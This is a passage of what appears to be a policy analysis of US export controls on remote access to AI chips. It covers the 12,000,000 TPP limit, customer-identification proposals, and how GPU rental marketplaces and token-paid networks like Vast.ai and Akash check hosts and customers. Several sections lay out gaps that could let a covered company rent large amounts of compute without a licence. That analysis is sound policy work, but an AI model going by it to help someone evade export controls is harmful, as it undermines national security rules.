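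A seller with only an email address and a card number, however, does not know that its customer is Chinese, and if nothing about the account looks suspicious, officials would struggle to show that the seller avoided finding out. The 2024 proposal would have listed the details that a seller must collect from every foreign customer. Section 744.24 instead makes the seller liable if it ignores what it knows or should suspect. That probably leads to a more careful check of a large lease than a standard form would, but it puts almost no pressure on a seller to check a customer who rents one machine for two days.

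### The limit counted in chips

The control applies when a data center provides access to chips with an aggregate total processing performance above 12,000,000. A chip's total processing performance is its speed multiplied by bit length, using the highest result if the chip can work at several bit lengths. The speed excludes gains from sparsity, a shortcut that lets a chip skip zeros, although manufacturers often include those gains in their advertised figures.

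Nvidia's published speed for the standard data center version of the H100 is 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers:

989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

An H100 server usually contains eight chips, so up to 94 servers stay within the limit. The H200 has more memory but the same processing speed, so its total is the same. That agrees with the Bureau of Industry and Security's January 2026 statement that the H200 scores below 21,000.

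Newer chips reach the limit much sooner. The table uses Nvidia's specifications for its Blackwell racks, which hold 72 chips each.

| Chip | Speed used, in trillions per second | TPP per chip | TPP per rack | Chips within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 989 at 16 bits | about 15,800 | – | about 760 |
| Blackwell (GB200 rack) | 2,500 at 16 bits | 40,000 | 2,880,000 | 300 |
| Blackwell Ultra (GB300 rack) | 15,000 at 4 bits | 60,000 | 4,320,000 | 200 |

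The limit allows at most four GB200 racks or two GB300 racks. The documented leases were far larger. INF Tech's 2,304 chips total about 92 million, nearly eight times the limit, and ByteDance's planned deployment in Malaysia would be more than 100 times the limit.

Total processing performance measures speed, so the length of the rental does not matter. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s for a year without triggering the control, while 800 for an afternoon would trigger it. At 16 bits, the limit equals 7.5 × 10^17 operations a second. Running at full speed for a year, or about 31.5 million seconds, chips at the limit would perform:

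7.5 × 10^17 × 31.5 million ≈ 2.4 × 10^25 operations

Real jobs would achieve perhaps a third to a half of this. Under the revoked Order 14110, American developers had to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Chips at the limit would need over four years to perform that many, even at full speed. A single cluster just below the limit is therefore poorly suited to training a frontier model from scratch, but adequate for adapting an existing model or running one for many users.

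It is unclear whether the threshold applies to each customer separately or to all customers headquartered in listed countries combined. The bureau's preamble refers in one place to computing power for "an entity" headquartered in a listed country, and elsewhere to "companies". A data center renting 500 H100s to each of ten Chinese startups would need no licence if the limit applied per customer, but would be more than six times over the limit if their rentals were combined. Morrison Foerster advises operators to consider separating the computing that serves these customers from the rest, which fits the combined reading better.

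### Linked data centers and small hosts

The limit applies to a single data center or to several "linked data centers" taken together. According to Morrison Foerster, data centers count as linked when a network lets them pool resources, share work and copy data to one another "as a unified whole", and a digital connection is enough. This definition clearly describes a cloud company that runs four buildings as one system, but it fits a rental platform much less well.

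A platform outside the United States might have 200 independent hosts, each offering one server with eight H100s. One server scores about 127,000, or roughly 1 percent of the limit. Together the 200 servers score about 25 million, more than twice the limit. A company from Shenzhen that rented 95 of them at once would exceed the computing power that section 744.24 allows without a licence, but only if the servers count as linked.

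There is a reasonable case for adding them up. The platform's software presents the machines to customers as one pool and directs each customer to whatever is free, which resembles sharing resources and balancing workloads. The definition, as the law firm reports it, does not require a common owner or a private cable between sites. Adding them up also fits the rule's purpose, since 760 chips are just as useful to a Chinese developer whether they have one owner or 95, provided the developer can make them work together. If separate ownership prevented aggregation, the rule would have an obvious gap.

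The first argument against this reading is that the hosts on an ordinary platform do not form a "unified whole". One host's machine does not send data to another's or take over its work, so a customer may lose the job if the host switches the server off. The definition also lists replicating data alongside sharing resources and balancing workloads, and independent hosts do not normally replicate each other's data. A shared booking website connects the hosts commercially, much as a travel website connects hotels. A prior question is whether one server in a spare room is a data center at all.

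The argument against linking facilities with different owners seems stronger for a platform that only matches customers with machines than for a network whose software combines many hosts' chips to run one job, since the network's machines exchange data and operate as a single system during the job. The bureau could settle the matter by stating whether separately owned facilities can be linked.

Aggregation alone would not make anyone liable. A host who rents out one server cannot see the other 94, so does not know the total. The platform can see it, but usually neither owns the machines nor operates the sites that house them. The preamble puts the duty to obtain a licence on the owner or operator of the overseas data center, or any "other party making the transfer". A prosecutor could argue that the platform makes the transfer when it assigns a machine to a customer, but that argument is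 untested. If it fails, the hosts could together exceed the limit without any one party both knowing the total and having a duty to obtain a licence.

### Data centers inside the United States

The preamble describes the control as applying to data centers "wherever located", but elsewhere refers to "overseas" and "foreign" data centers. The legal trigger mostly resolves this inconsistency. If Nvidia sells a chip to a data center in Texas, the sale is not an export, because the chip does not leave the country. It is not an in-country transfer either, because the export regulations use that term for transfers within a foreign country. Renting out that chip to a company in Beijing therefore does not appear to require a licence under section 744.24. "Wherever located" is better understood as covering every foreign country, including close allies.

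SemiAnalysis's *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) also concludes that Chinese companies can still legally build data centers in the United States and use them from abroad. The Carnegie Endowment thinks Chinese companies are probably doing something like this already, but it has much less information about this than about Southeast Asia. It suspects that most of them prefer to rent elsewhere because US agencies can collect intelligence more easily on US soil.

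Among small sellers, the two American approaches cover almost opposite groups. The host in Ohio who rents out eight GPUs would have to identify customers under the 2024 proposal, if it ever took effect, but the remote access rule does not seem to cover that host's rentals. The remote access rule does cover a foreign company with its own chips, which the 2024 proposal leaves out, but only if the company knowingly serves large enough Chinese customers.

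### Existing leases and open questions

Data centers that were already providing this much computing to covered customers have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions", according to the preamble. This is a threat to cut off new chips, which would hurt a company that already has all the hardware it wants much less than one that plans to expand. Chips that were already in transit on November 19 can still arrive until December 21, 2026, if they meet certain conditions.

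The government may have chosen this threat because its legal position on old leases is uncertain. For 17 years the bureau had held that the export rules did not cover supplying computing capacity, and many data centers signed contracts on that basis. Morrison Foerster says the new document makes "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of those earlier deployments. A data center owner facing punishment for past rentals would presumably cite the 2009 and 2014 opinions in its defense.

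The interim final rule already binds companies, though the bureau will accept comments on any of the changes until January 19, 2027. Morrison Foerster singles out the 12,000,000 limit and the method of aggregation as issues that industry should raise. Large cloud companies would probably ask for a higher limit and a narrow definition of linked data centers. Few individual hosts are likely to comment, although that definition is among the parts of the rule that matter most to platforms built on their machines.

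### The first weeks

The reported effects so far concern large sellers. SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or sellers delayed or cancelled after the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *US rule on Nov 19 closes remote-access loophole* (2026), a news summary of the firm's article. Delayed contracts may still go ahead with a licence, so some of this business may not be permanently lost. Nanos and colleagues also cite a report in the Korean outlet Chosun Biz that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries. Banks have reportedly paused loans for related projects, and some data center operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips.

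Other owners want to keep the chips and find new renters. *B300 rental prices fall as Asia's data centres look for US buyers* (Stan, 2026) summarizes a Bloomberg interview with Ronit Jain, whose New York startup Liquid Compute is building an exchange for computing capacity. Jain said that Asian neoclouds that had been selling to Tencent and other Chinese companies now have excess capacity and are looking for brokers to find US buyers for it. On Liquid Compute's index, the hourly rent of a B300, a Blackwell Ultra chip, fell 7 percent, from $7.72 at the end of October to $7.19 on November 24.

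A single month of data from a company that wants to trade capacity is weak evidence, and some of the fall came before the rule. The price was still 58 percent higher than the $4.55 of a year earlier. New orders for B300s were taking 26 to 40 weeks to arrive, which doesn't suggest a surplus. A single B300 server was selling for up to $3.4 million on the grey market in Shenzhen. Chinese demand had clearly not disappeared, even as capacity intended for it became available elsewhere.

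Malaysia told 117 approved data center projects to comply with the American rule, according to a Financial Times report that Stan cites. Its cooperation matters because American officials cannot easily inspect data centers in Johor. The bureau has threatened countries that tolerate evasion with penalties, including import restrictions and tighter controls on the chips they can buy.

### The Remote Access Security Act

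Congress may give the bureau a firmer legal basis. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026. In *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026), the law firm Crowell told cloud companies to expect closer scrutiny of foreign customers, particularly those with possible ties to China. As of early December the bill had not become law. Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* lists the sponsors of the Senate version, S. 3519, as Republicans David McCormick and Tom Cotton and Democrats Ron Wyden and Chris Coons.

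An earlier version, introduced in September 2024, stalled in the Senate. The law firm Freshfields says the current bill has a meaningful chance of passing because it has broad support in the House and sponsors from both parties in the Senate. It could also pass as part of the annual defense bill, which Congress treats as essential.

The bill would give the bureau explicit authority to regulate remote access to controlled items. Under section 744.24, officials have to connect each prohibited rental to an export or transfer of chips. With the new authority, they could write a rule about the rental itself, which could cover chips that have never left the United States. The bureau would still have to decide whether to use that power and what size of rental a rule should cover.

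The Senate bill's wording could limit what such a rule covers. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, supports the bill, S. 3519, but argues that its definition of cloud infrastructure services is too narrow and should be expanded. A narrow definition would matter most for sellers that do not look like ordinary cloud companies, such as a website that rents out other people's machines.

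## How peer-to-peer rental platforms and small resellers work

A peer-to-peer rental platform usually knows more about the customer than the host who owns the machine, because the platform opens the customer's account and takes the payment, while the host sees little more than a job running on a server. In a resale chain, only the last seller deals with the user. An identification duty therefore works best if it falls on whichever company holds the user's account, but the 2024 proposal does not make clear whether a rental platform would have that duty.

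### One rental from start to finish

Vast.ai and Runpod are two established platforms. To list a server on Vast.ai, a host opens an account, completes identity verification, accepts a hosting agreement, installs Vast.ai's software and sets a price, according to *Turn Idle GPUs Into Revenue*, the company's page for prospective hosts. The server then appears on the marketplace among thousands of other listings.

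The host chooses an hourly price for each GPU, separate prices for storage and data transfer, and an end date for the offer. The host can also divide the server, for example by renting out its GPUs in pairs to different customers. Once a customer accepts the offer, the host can't change that customer's terms before the end date, but can charge new customers more. Customers who want to pay less can bid for an interruptible rental, which pauses when somebody outbids them or rents the GPU at the full price.

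Runpod gives its hosts less control over prices. Ordinary hourly prices are consistent across the platform, and hosts can set only a minimum bid for interruptible rentals, according to Runpod's *Community Cloud host program*.

On Vast.ai, customers filter offers by GPU type and other features, then pick one. SemiAnalysis complains in *ClusterMAX 2.0*, its review of GPU clouds, that customers can generally see which country a machine is in but not who runs it. Larger companies also match buyers and sellers without naming them. Nvidia runs a service that introduces customers to cloud companies. Under its *Compute MatchMake System Terms and Conditions*, it protects the identities of both sides during selection and negotiation so that they choose on technical grounds. On another marketplace, SF Compute, each listing specifies the price, start time, duration, region, type of machine and number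 of servers.

Vast.ai normally runs the customer's job in a container, a closed-off part of the server with its own files, processes and network settings. The container separates customers on the same server, but the host still administers the machine. The hosting terms require hosts to protect customers' data. In *Our Commitment to Security and Compliance*, Vast.ai adds that hosts have little incentive to look at the data because they would risk a reputation that took time to build. These protections are weaker than a technical barrier, and they also mean that the host, who is closest to the hardware, has promised not to examine what customers do with it.

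Customers pay Vast.ai in advance. According to its *Billing* page, the company takes card payments through Stripe and cryptocurrency through BitPay and Crypto.com, then deducts GPU charges by the second. Storage and data transfer cost extra. Vast.ai pays hosts through a service such as PayPal, Wise or Stripe, and the first payout arrives after about two weeks.

Vast.ai's *GPU Hosting Earnings Calculator* calculates the host's earnings from the asking price and notes that the customer's price may also cover marketplace operations and support. It is unclear how much Vast.ai adds to that asking price, or what share Runpod keeps.

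### Who holds the records

When a customer deletes a rented machine, the data on it disappears immediately, but the platform keeps its business records. *Vast.ai Documentation* lists functions for retrieving an account's invoices, the IP addresses that have accessed it, and a host's earnings. Under its *Privacy Policy* (2025), Vast.ai may collect users' names, postal and email addresses, telephone numbers and payment details. It keeps some personal information after a user closes an account, partly to assist investigations. It may disclose the information it holds in response to a subpoena or even a government agency's request for cooperation.

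These categories overlap heavily with the list in the 2024 proposal but don't include a company's beneficial owners. Other platforms collect similar details. TensorDock's privacy policy mentions names, email addresses, bank account information and billing addresses. But users type in much of this information themselves, so a platform can hold a name and address without knowing whether they are real.

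Vast.ai passes card numbers straight to Stripe and never stores them, so an investigator tracing a card would have to ask Stripe or the bank that issued it.

The host holds the least information about the customer. It can see which GPUs are busy and, because customers connect directly to the server, its network equipment could record their IP addresses. Vast.ai gives hosts no established way to message customers or ask them for identification.

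### Checks on hosts

Platforms have strong reasons to identify their hosts, since platforms pay hosts and customers trust hosts with data. Runpod requires every host to complete KYC verification, and larger hosts must also sign a provider agreement. Vast.ai compiles documents on the identity, ownership structure and source of funds of the data center companies in its "secure cloud", and requires them to hold ISO 27001 certification for information security. The page describing these checks appears to date from 2024, so the details may have changed.

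Taxes give a platform another reason to keep records on hosts. According to QuickPod's *Payouts & Taxes*, the platform sends a US tax form to American hosts who earn $600 or more in a year.

Calling checks on hosts "KYC" is confusing because they cover the platform's suppliers and don't identify the people who rent the GPUs. Vast.ai's "verified" label is also easy to misread, because it doesn't indicate who owns a server. According to the company's guide to *verification stages*, a server earns the label by passing automated tests of reliability, network stability and performance.

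Runpod has stopped accepting new hosts to its Community Cloud, which rents out individual owners' machines, although existing hosts can continue. Plushcap (2026), which summarizes company blogs, attributes the decision to growing demand for infrastructure with security and health-privacy certifications. Runpod now meets that demand through its Secure Cloud. This is only one company's decision, but it shows that customers' requirements can push a platform toward better-documented suppliers without any KYC rule.

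### Checks on customers

A platform may check customers in ways it doesn't advertise, for instance to catch stolen cards, so it is easier to judge what each type of check can establish than how carefully a particular company checks.

An email check confirms only that the customer can read messages sent to the address. A company address shows slightly more, because the customer must have access to that company's email system. Nvidia's matching service requires a business email address, and registrants must confirm that they can sign contracts for their organization, but that organization could still be a shell company.

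When a card payment succeeds, the seller knows that a bank issued the card to somebody. Banks generally have to identify their customers, but the seller benefits from that check without seeing its results. The cardholder may be an employee, a client or the victim of a theft. The seller also can't tell from a card issued in Singapore that the customer's parent company is in Shenzhen. If the customer pays in cryptocurrency, the wallet address can be traced to a person only if an exchange or payment company has identified the wallet's owner.

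Business details are more useful for export controls. A seller can look up a registration number in an official register to confirm that a company exists and find out where it is registered. Some registers also list directors or owners. To find the ultimate parent's headquarters, which matters for the remote access rule, the seller may have to trace ownership through several holding companies. The seller would also need to confirm that the person placing the order represents the company.

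The *Privacy Policy* of Clore.ai, another GPU rental platform, lists the information it collects where its procedures require identity verification: government-issued identification, proof of address and a selfie or "liveness" check, which tests whether a real person is in front of the camera. These records connect an account to a person, but a genuine passport doesn't show whom its holder works for. They would therefore help an investigator looking for a hacker more than an official enforcing export controls.

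Sanctions screening compares the customer's name with government lists of people and companies that sellers may not deal with. It works only if the seller has already checked that the name is real. Sellers may also ask customers for a declaration. ConductAtlas' *Export Controls and Sanctions Compliance* quotes terms under which Runpod's customers declare that they are not on a sanctions list, that nobody on such a list owns them, and that they are not in an embargoed place such as Iran or North Korea. A false declaration gives Runpod grounds to close the account, but the declaration alone doesn't show whether the customer told the truth.

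Runpod's clause deals with sanctions law and does not name China among the embargoed places, so a Chinese company could truthfully accept it. A seller would have to ask a different question to identify customers covered by the remote access rule.

### A chain with two intermediaries

Resale puts more companies between the user and the hardware's owner. Suppose a data center owner in Norway leases 64 GPUs for a year to a wholesaler in London. The wholesaler rents eight of them by the month to a small cloud company in Dubai, which rents them out by the hour. A developer opens an account there and uses all eight for a weekend.

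| Seller | What it knows about its own customer | What it knows about the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Data center owner | The wholesaler's company details, bank account and contract | No name; perhaps when the GPUs are busy and how much data they send |
| Wholesaler | The small cloud company's details and payments | No name; only which company has the eight GPUs |
| Small cloud company | The developer's account, payment and login records | Whatever it asked for, which may be only an email address and a card |

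An investigator who traced a cyberattack to one of these GPUs would probably start with the data center, because the machine's internet address leads there. The owner could name the wholesaler, the wholesaler could name the small cloud company, and only that company could name the developer. The investigator would need cooperation in three countries, and would still fail if the small company had never established the developer's name or had deleted its logs. Careful checks by the owner and the wholesaler wouldn't prevent this, because each would have checked only the next company in the chain.

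Sellers can pass some duties to resellers by contract. CloudClusters' *Terms of Service*, for example, requires a reseller to ensure that its own users comply with the same terms. That clause makes the reseller responsible for its users' behavior but does not require it to identify them. A supplier relying on such a clause would probably learn of a breach only after it had caused a problem.

Some intermediaries leave the user's identity visible to the cloud company. For example, dstack, which manages GPU jobs for its customers, lets them connect cloud accounts they already have. The cloud company bills the customer directly under their existing contract, so it knows as much about them as it would without dstack. When an intermediary instead rents capacity through its own account and resells it, the supplier no longer sees who the user is.

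A small seller could also rent machines through a peer-to-peer platform and then rent them out again. The platform would know the seller, but the host would know neither the seller nor the user.

### Who is the provider?

Under the 2024 proposal, the duty to verify customers depends on who "offers" the service. The proposal doesn't define "offers", which on a platform could describe the company, the host or both.

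The proposal's definitions of a customer and an account favor treating the platform as the provider. The Bureau of Industry and Security defined a customer as someone who contracts with a provider "to create or maintain" an account, and an account as a formal business relationship in which transaction details "are recorded". On Vast.ai, the customer opens the account with the company, and the company records the transactions. The bureau also said that IaaS includes services where the consumer "contracts with a third party to provide access" to hardware, which fits a rental platform well.

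Vast.ai's *Data Processing Agreement* calls the company a "Service Provider" to the customer. This is weak evidence, because the agreement concerns data protection, where the term has a separate meaning. Vast.ai would at least count as a US person, since it identified itself as a Delaware corporation in the forum thread *Vast.ai*.

A platform could argue that the host is the provider. The host supplies the machine, promises to keep it running and, on Vast.ai, sets the price. The proposal covers "unmanaged" services, in which the provider is responsible only for keeping the product available, and hosts do roughly that. Runpod's terms, quoted in ConductAtlas' *Runpod Not Party to Host-Consumer Interactions*, describe the company as "only the venue to connect Hosts with consumers". Vast.ai promises the tools to "become your own cloud provider" on its page for hosts.

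A regulator wouldn't have to accept either company's description of itself. Runpod's consistent hourly prices, for example, suggest that it does more than introduce two parties who then negotiate. Making the host alone responsible would be impractical, because the host doesn't deal with customers and couldn't verify their identities without the platform's help.

The bureau's wording allows both the platform and its hosts to be providers, since it covers resellers and their suppliers, and a platform could count as a reseller of its hosts' capacity. This is probably the most natural reading, but it would work badly in practice. One clause lets a reseller adopt its supplier's identification program. On a platform the host is the supplier, and it would make far more sense for the host to adopt the platform's program.

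A platform might also argue that a container isn't IaaS, but the argument is weak. The definition mentions customers running their own operating systems, and a container shares part of the host's. However, the definition also includes services in which the provider manages part of the system, and container customers can still install software of their choice. Vast.ai also offers virtual machines with full operating systems.

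The choice of provider matters most when the host and the platform are in different countries. The table assumes that hosts keep their machines in their own country and that foreign platforms have no US presence.

| Host | Platform | If only the platform is the provider | If only the host is the provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | United States | The platform must identify foreign customers | The host must identify foreign customers |
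| Abroad | United States | The platform must do so if the product counts as US-owned | Nobody has the duty |
| United States | Abroad | Nobody has the duty | The host must identify foreign customers |
| Abroad | Abroad | Nobody has the duty | Nobody has the duty |

Suppose a Polish host rents out a server in Warsaw through Vast.ai. Because the server is outside the United States, the know-your-customer duty applies only if a US person owns the product. If the product is the server, the host owns it and the rule doesn't cover the rental. If the product is the rental service, Vast.ai is more plausibly the owner. The proposal defines an IaaS product as "a product or service offered to a consumer". That gives the bureau a reasonable argument for covering the rental, but only if it treats the platform as a provider.

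### The size of the market

The available figures suggest that peer-to-peer platforms are small compared with the larger cloud companies. Sacra, which researches private companies for investors, calls Vast.ai the largest GPU marketplace and, in an undated estimate, says it has over 17,000 GPUs from 350 hosts. Vast.ai advertises "hundreds of hosts" and more than 120,000 users, which is consistent with Sacra's estimate but doesn't confirm the number of GPUs.

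Sacra's figures work out to an average of about 49 GPUs per host, or roughly six eight-GPU servers, so most of the capacity probably belongs to businesses rather than hobbyists. The GPUs range from gaming cards such as the RTX 4090 to data center chips such as the H100 and B300. Most gaming cards fall outside the US chip controls, so a total count doesn't show how many of the GPUs are controlled.

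Megaspeed had imported 136,000 chips by November 2025, eight times Sacra's estimate of Vast.ai's total. The Megaspeed figure is more reliable because it comes from customs records, although it counts imports rather than chips available to rent. ByteDance's planned deployment in Malaysia would use more than twice as many chips as Sacra estimates for Vast.ai.

For revenue, Sacra's figures allow only a rough calculation. It gives a price of about $1.74 an hour for an interruptible H100 on Vast.ai. If all 17,000 GPUs earned that much for every hour of a year, customers would pay:

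17,000 × $1.74 × 8,760 hours ≈ $259 million

CoreWeave's 2024 revenue of $1.9 billion was more than seven times the $259 million estimate for Vast.ai. Vast.ai's customers probably spend well below that estimate, because gaming cards are cheaper and GPUs sometimes sit idle. However, newer chips cost more than an H100, and Sacra's price may be out of date. Hosts also receive much of what customers pay. Runpod doesn't publish how heavily customers use its hosts' machines. The hyperscalers are far larger, but their cloud revenue isn't directly comparable because it includes much besides GPU rental.

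Even a small platform can have a lot of computing power by the standards of the remote access rule. The rule's limit is about 760 H100s, and Vast.ai has more than 20 times that many GPUs, according to Sacra.

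## How token-paid compute networks work

On a platform such as Vast.ai, one company opens the customer's account and takes the payment, so regulators have an obvious company to make responsible for identifying customers. A token-paid network handles accounts and payments through a blockchain, a public record that many independent computers keep and update under shared rules. This lets customers and hosts do business without accounts at an intermediary company. But every GPU still has an owner, and on Akash, one of the best-documented networks, a company still writes the core software.

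### One job on Akash

The customer first writes a short file that lists the programs to run, the hardware they need, the highest acceptable price and any requirements about location. Akash Network's *Deployments & Lifecycle* sets out what happens next:

1. The customer posts the request to the blockchain with a deposit of at least about $5. The network's software holds this money in escrow and pays the host from it.
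2. Hosts have about five minutes to bid. Each bid includes a price and some information about the host.
3. The customer accepts a bid. This creates a lease on the blockchain and reserves the host's hardware.
4. The customer sends detailed instructions directly to the host, which starts the job, usually within a minute.
5. About every six seconds, when the blockchain adds a new block of records, the escrow account pays the host.
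6. The job ends when the customer closes it or the money runs out. The host can also end it, though this is rare. The customer gets back anything unspent.

Prices are in ACT, a credit worth about a dollar that customers can't transfer to each other. The blockchain adds about 600 blocks an hour, so a host that bids 0.01 ACT per block earns:

0.01 × 600 = 6 ACT, or about $6 an hour

Akash introduced a token called ACT on March 23, 2026. Customers could previously pay in a digital currency pegged to the dollar, so usage grew without creating demand for Akash's own token, AKT, as Javed (2026) explains in *Q1 2026 Report*. Now the customer's payment buys AKT on the open market, and the software destroys those tokens and issues ACT in their place. The host receives ACT and can exchange it for newly created AKT at the current price.

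If a customer buys $100 of computing when AKT costs $0.50, the software destroys 200 tokens. If the price has fallen to $0.40 when the host collects payment, the software creates 250 tokens and the supply grows by 50. If the price has risen to $0.80, it creates only 125 and the supply shrinks by 75. The customer and host can therefore agree on a price in dollars, although the host receives tokens.

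The blockchain permanently records the request, the bids, the lease and the price, so outsiders can learn more about a rental on Akash than about one on Vast.ai. But it identifies each side only by a wallet address, a string of letters and numbers, and the detailed instructions stay with the host. Some customers pay by card, an option that Akash Network's *Architectural Overview* mentions. They are easier to identify because a payment company and a bank have records of the cardholder, even though the host does not.

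### Deposits and proofs

A host on Akash puts down a deposit with each bid and gets it back when the bid closes, according to older documentation from Akash Network. Some other networks require hosts to lock up tokens for as long as they offer hardware, and take some of those tokens if a host cheats or keeps going offline. This penalty, called slashing, works on anonymous hosts because the network already holds their tokens, but it can punish only misconduct that the network can detect. A host that never asked who its customer was would lose nothing unless the network required that check and could confirm it had happened.

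Networks also have to confirm that the hardware exists, because a host can make an ordinary machine report that it contains an expensive GPU. A network can give connected machines test jobs that only the real hardware could finish in time, as the network io.net does every hour. Akash has relied on people to vouch for hosts. Under Akash Network's *Trusted Providers*, a third party that both sides trust can endorse a host, and customers can limit their requests to endorsed hosts. Checking by hand is slow, and Akash Network's *Hardware Verification using Trusted Execution* warns that the problem gets worse once the network pays out incentives without human review.

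By mid-2026 Akash's developers were building a more thorough system for verifying hosts. Overclock Labs, the company behind Akash's software, asked the network's community fund for $292,581 to cover a quarter's work, part of it on this system (*Core Engineering*, 2026). The company acknowledged in the request that customers had "no trustworthy, on-chain signal" of a host's quality or authenticity. Under the design, Akash Network's *AEP-86*, the system would grade hosts by how deeply an auditor had checked them. Customers want to know that the hardware is genuine and located where the host claims, and that the operator is accountable.

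Akash is adding these checks to win customers who run serious workloads, much as Runpod moved toward better-documented suppliers. The checks would help a regulator find hosts, but like those on Vast.ai and Runpod hosts, they do not identify the people who rent the GPUs.

The same funding request covers confidential computing, which stops a host from reading a customer's data. Akash announced this feature in July 2026, in a post that Simplify's *Akash Network* reproduces, and acknowledged that customers had previously relied on hosts' reputations and on audits. Customers with sensitive data have good reason to want the feature, but it leaves the host knowing even less about what the customer is doing.

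Other networks limit what customers can run. Render has focused on graphics rendering, according to *Akash Network Pitches the Homenode Thesis*. A service that only lets customers upload scenes to be rendered probably isn't IaaS, because customers don't choose the software.

### Rewards for GPUs that nobody rents

New networks struggle to attract customers until they have GPUs, and to attract GPU owners until they have customers. Many try to solve this by paying owners in tokens just for keeping their machines connected. The network can create the tokens itself, so it doesn't need revenue to start paying.

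Without token rewards, an owner who expects no customers has no reason to connect a machine. Suppose electricity for an idle gaming PC costs $1 a day and the daily reward is worth $2. The owner gains by leaving the PC connected all year, even if nobody ever uses it. The network can therefore advertise a large supply of machines even if it has few customers, as long as its rewards exceed the owners' costs. If the token's price falls by more than half, the owner has a reason to disconnect.

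Faking a GPU is cheaper than supplying a real one. In April 2024, io.net hosts were earning rewards ahead of the release of the network's token. Idle machines could earn rewards, and machines with jobs could earn more, according to notes from the time titled *Token and Reward Related News*. The Block's *Solana-based DePIN io.net CEO claims network was attacked in detailed postmortem* describes a report by the network's chief executive, Ahmad Shadid, that about 1.8 million fake GPUs had tried to connect. Protos' *Solana project CEO says ‘sybil attackers’ gamed metric hoping for airdrop* adds that people were selling virtual GPUs, and that someone had used leaked user IDs to make fake machines appear on io.net's public display.

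After io.net tightened its security, the number of active GPU connections fell from 600,000 to 10,000, according to ABMedia's *io.net回應攻擊事件* (2024). The higher number was inflated and the lower one left out genuine hosts who had not yet restarted and updated their software, so neither is a good estimate of the real supply. Shadid's 1.8 million also counts attempts to connect, many of which io.net may have blocked.

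Akash has subsidized real hardware on a much smaller scale. In early 2026, Overclock Labs' *PIP3.5* asked the community fund to help keep 120 data center GPUs on the network for a year. The budget pays for every hour of the year, whether or not anyone rents the GPUs. For 64 H200s at $2 an hour, for example:

64 × $2 × 8,760 hours ≈ $1.12 million

The full cost of the 120 GPUs was about $1.67 million, much of which would come from money the fund had already set aside for newer chips. By comparison, customers across the whole network paid $253,250 for leases in the first quarter of 2026, according to TokenPost's *Akash Activates Burn-Mint Model to Link Compute Demand With AKT Value*, a summary of a report by the research firm Messari. At that rate, they would pay about $1 million a year.

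Overclock Labs reports that between December 2024 and November 2025, average use of the subsidized GPU models ranged from 56 to 62 percent. Revenue later recovered to about $4,950 a day in May 2026, according to a figure quoted in *Akash Network AKT* (2026). But Overclock Labs warned that popular GPUs would leave Akash if their contracts ended without new funding, which suggests that rent alone wasn't enough to keep them there. Akash Network (2024) has drafted a plan to automate these incentives, basing them on the type of hardware and how long a host supplies it.

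### Claimed and rented capacity in 2026

Akash publishes enough data to compare its supply with its use. For io.net, only the claimed supply is available.

| Network and date | GPUs on the network | GPUs rented | Share rented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akash, average for January–March 2026 | 334 | 84 | 25% |
| Akash, June 23, 2026 | 249 | 119 | 48% |
| io.net, early 2026 | over 300,000 claimed | unclear | unclear |

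TokenPost gives Akash's first-quarter utilization as 33.7 percent, which doesn't match the 84 and 334 in the same article. Messari may have averaged daily percentages. Either way, the network was small. Even if all 334 GPUs had been H100s, they would have come to less than half the remote access rule's limit of about 760, and many were probably less powerful.

Akash's use was low even though GPUs were scarce at the time. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reported that on-demand rentals had sold out and that the price of a one-year H100 contract had risen almost 40 percent between October 2025 and March 2026. Customers short of GPUs evidently didn't consider most of those on Akash a good substitute.

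Some listed GPUs may also have been unavailable in practice. In *Akash Network*, an undated review, Nanos, Nishball and Patel report that they tried to rent an H100 or H200 on the network and could not get one. They then waited hours for a bid on a consumer RTX 4090 and received none. They concluded that the network was "basically not ready for any workloads". That was one attempt, and others had more success, since customers opened thousands of leases each month in early 2026.

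The io.net figure would be more than twice the number of chips Megaspeed imported, but it is a company's claim reported by a minor news site. The figure does not show how many of those GPUs are powerful enough for AI training or how many have paying customers. Given the events of 2024, a count of connected machines is weak evidence of how much capacity a developer could use.

### Who could check the customer

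Two blockchain trade groups told the Bureau of Industry and Security in April 2024 that its identification proposal did not suit decentralized systems. The Blockchain Association (2024) argued that participants in a blockchain generally have no accounts or "formal business relationship" with users, and that the proposed checks need a central company to run them. The Digital Chamber added in its *Comments on E.O. 13984/E.O. 14110* (2024) that decentralized providers are often small and may have no direct relationship with their customers.

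These arguments fit the computers that maintain a blockchain much better than GPU hosts. Both groups pointed out that blockchain systems mostly run predefined software, which puts them outside the definition of IaaS. That is true of a computer that only checks transactions, but a host on Akash runs the programs the customer chooses.

An Akash lease also resembles an "account" as the bureau defines it. The host agrees to serve a particular wallet at a set price, and the blockchain records the details of the transaction. A host could argue that dealing with an unknown wallet for a few minutes isn't a formal business relationship, but the proposal has never taken effect, so no court has had to decide the question.

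At least five parties could have a duty to identify the customer.

| Party | What it knows about the customer | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Company that writes the software | Nothing, unless it also runs a website | Other people can copy and run open-source code |
| Website operator | Sign-up details and perhaps card payments | Not every rental goes through its website |
| Host | The wallet address, the lease and the job's instructions | It may be one person with a few machines |
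| Token issuer | Usually nothing after the first sale | On Akash, software creates new tokens automatically |
| Exchange | The identity of people who trade the token | It can't see what they use the token for |

The website operator is the most practical choice for checking customers' identities because it already deals with them and could ask for their details before taking payment. For these rentals, it differs little from a peer-to-peer platform. The host has the clearest legal responsibility, since it supplies the hardware and can decline to bid. A US host would fall under the proposal's definition of a provider more easily than a company that only publishes code.

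Hosts could meet a duty to verify customers without each inspecting passports. The Digital Chamber suggested zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method that lets people prove a fact about themselves without revealing the underlying information. A trusted company could check a customer's identity once and attach a credential to the customer's wallet, and hosts could limit their bids to requests from wallets with a credential. The idea would be familiar on Akash, which already lets customers choose hosts that a third party has vouched for. The company issuing credentials would still have to keep customers' names so that investigators could request them.

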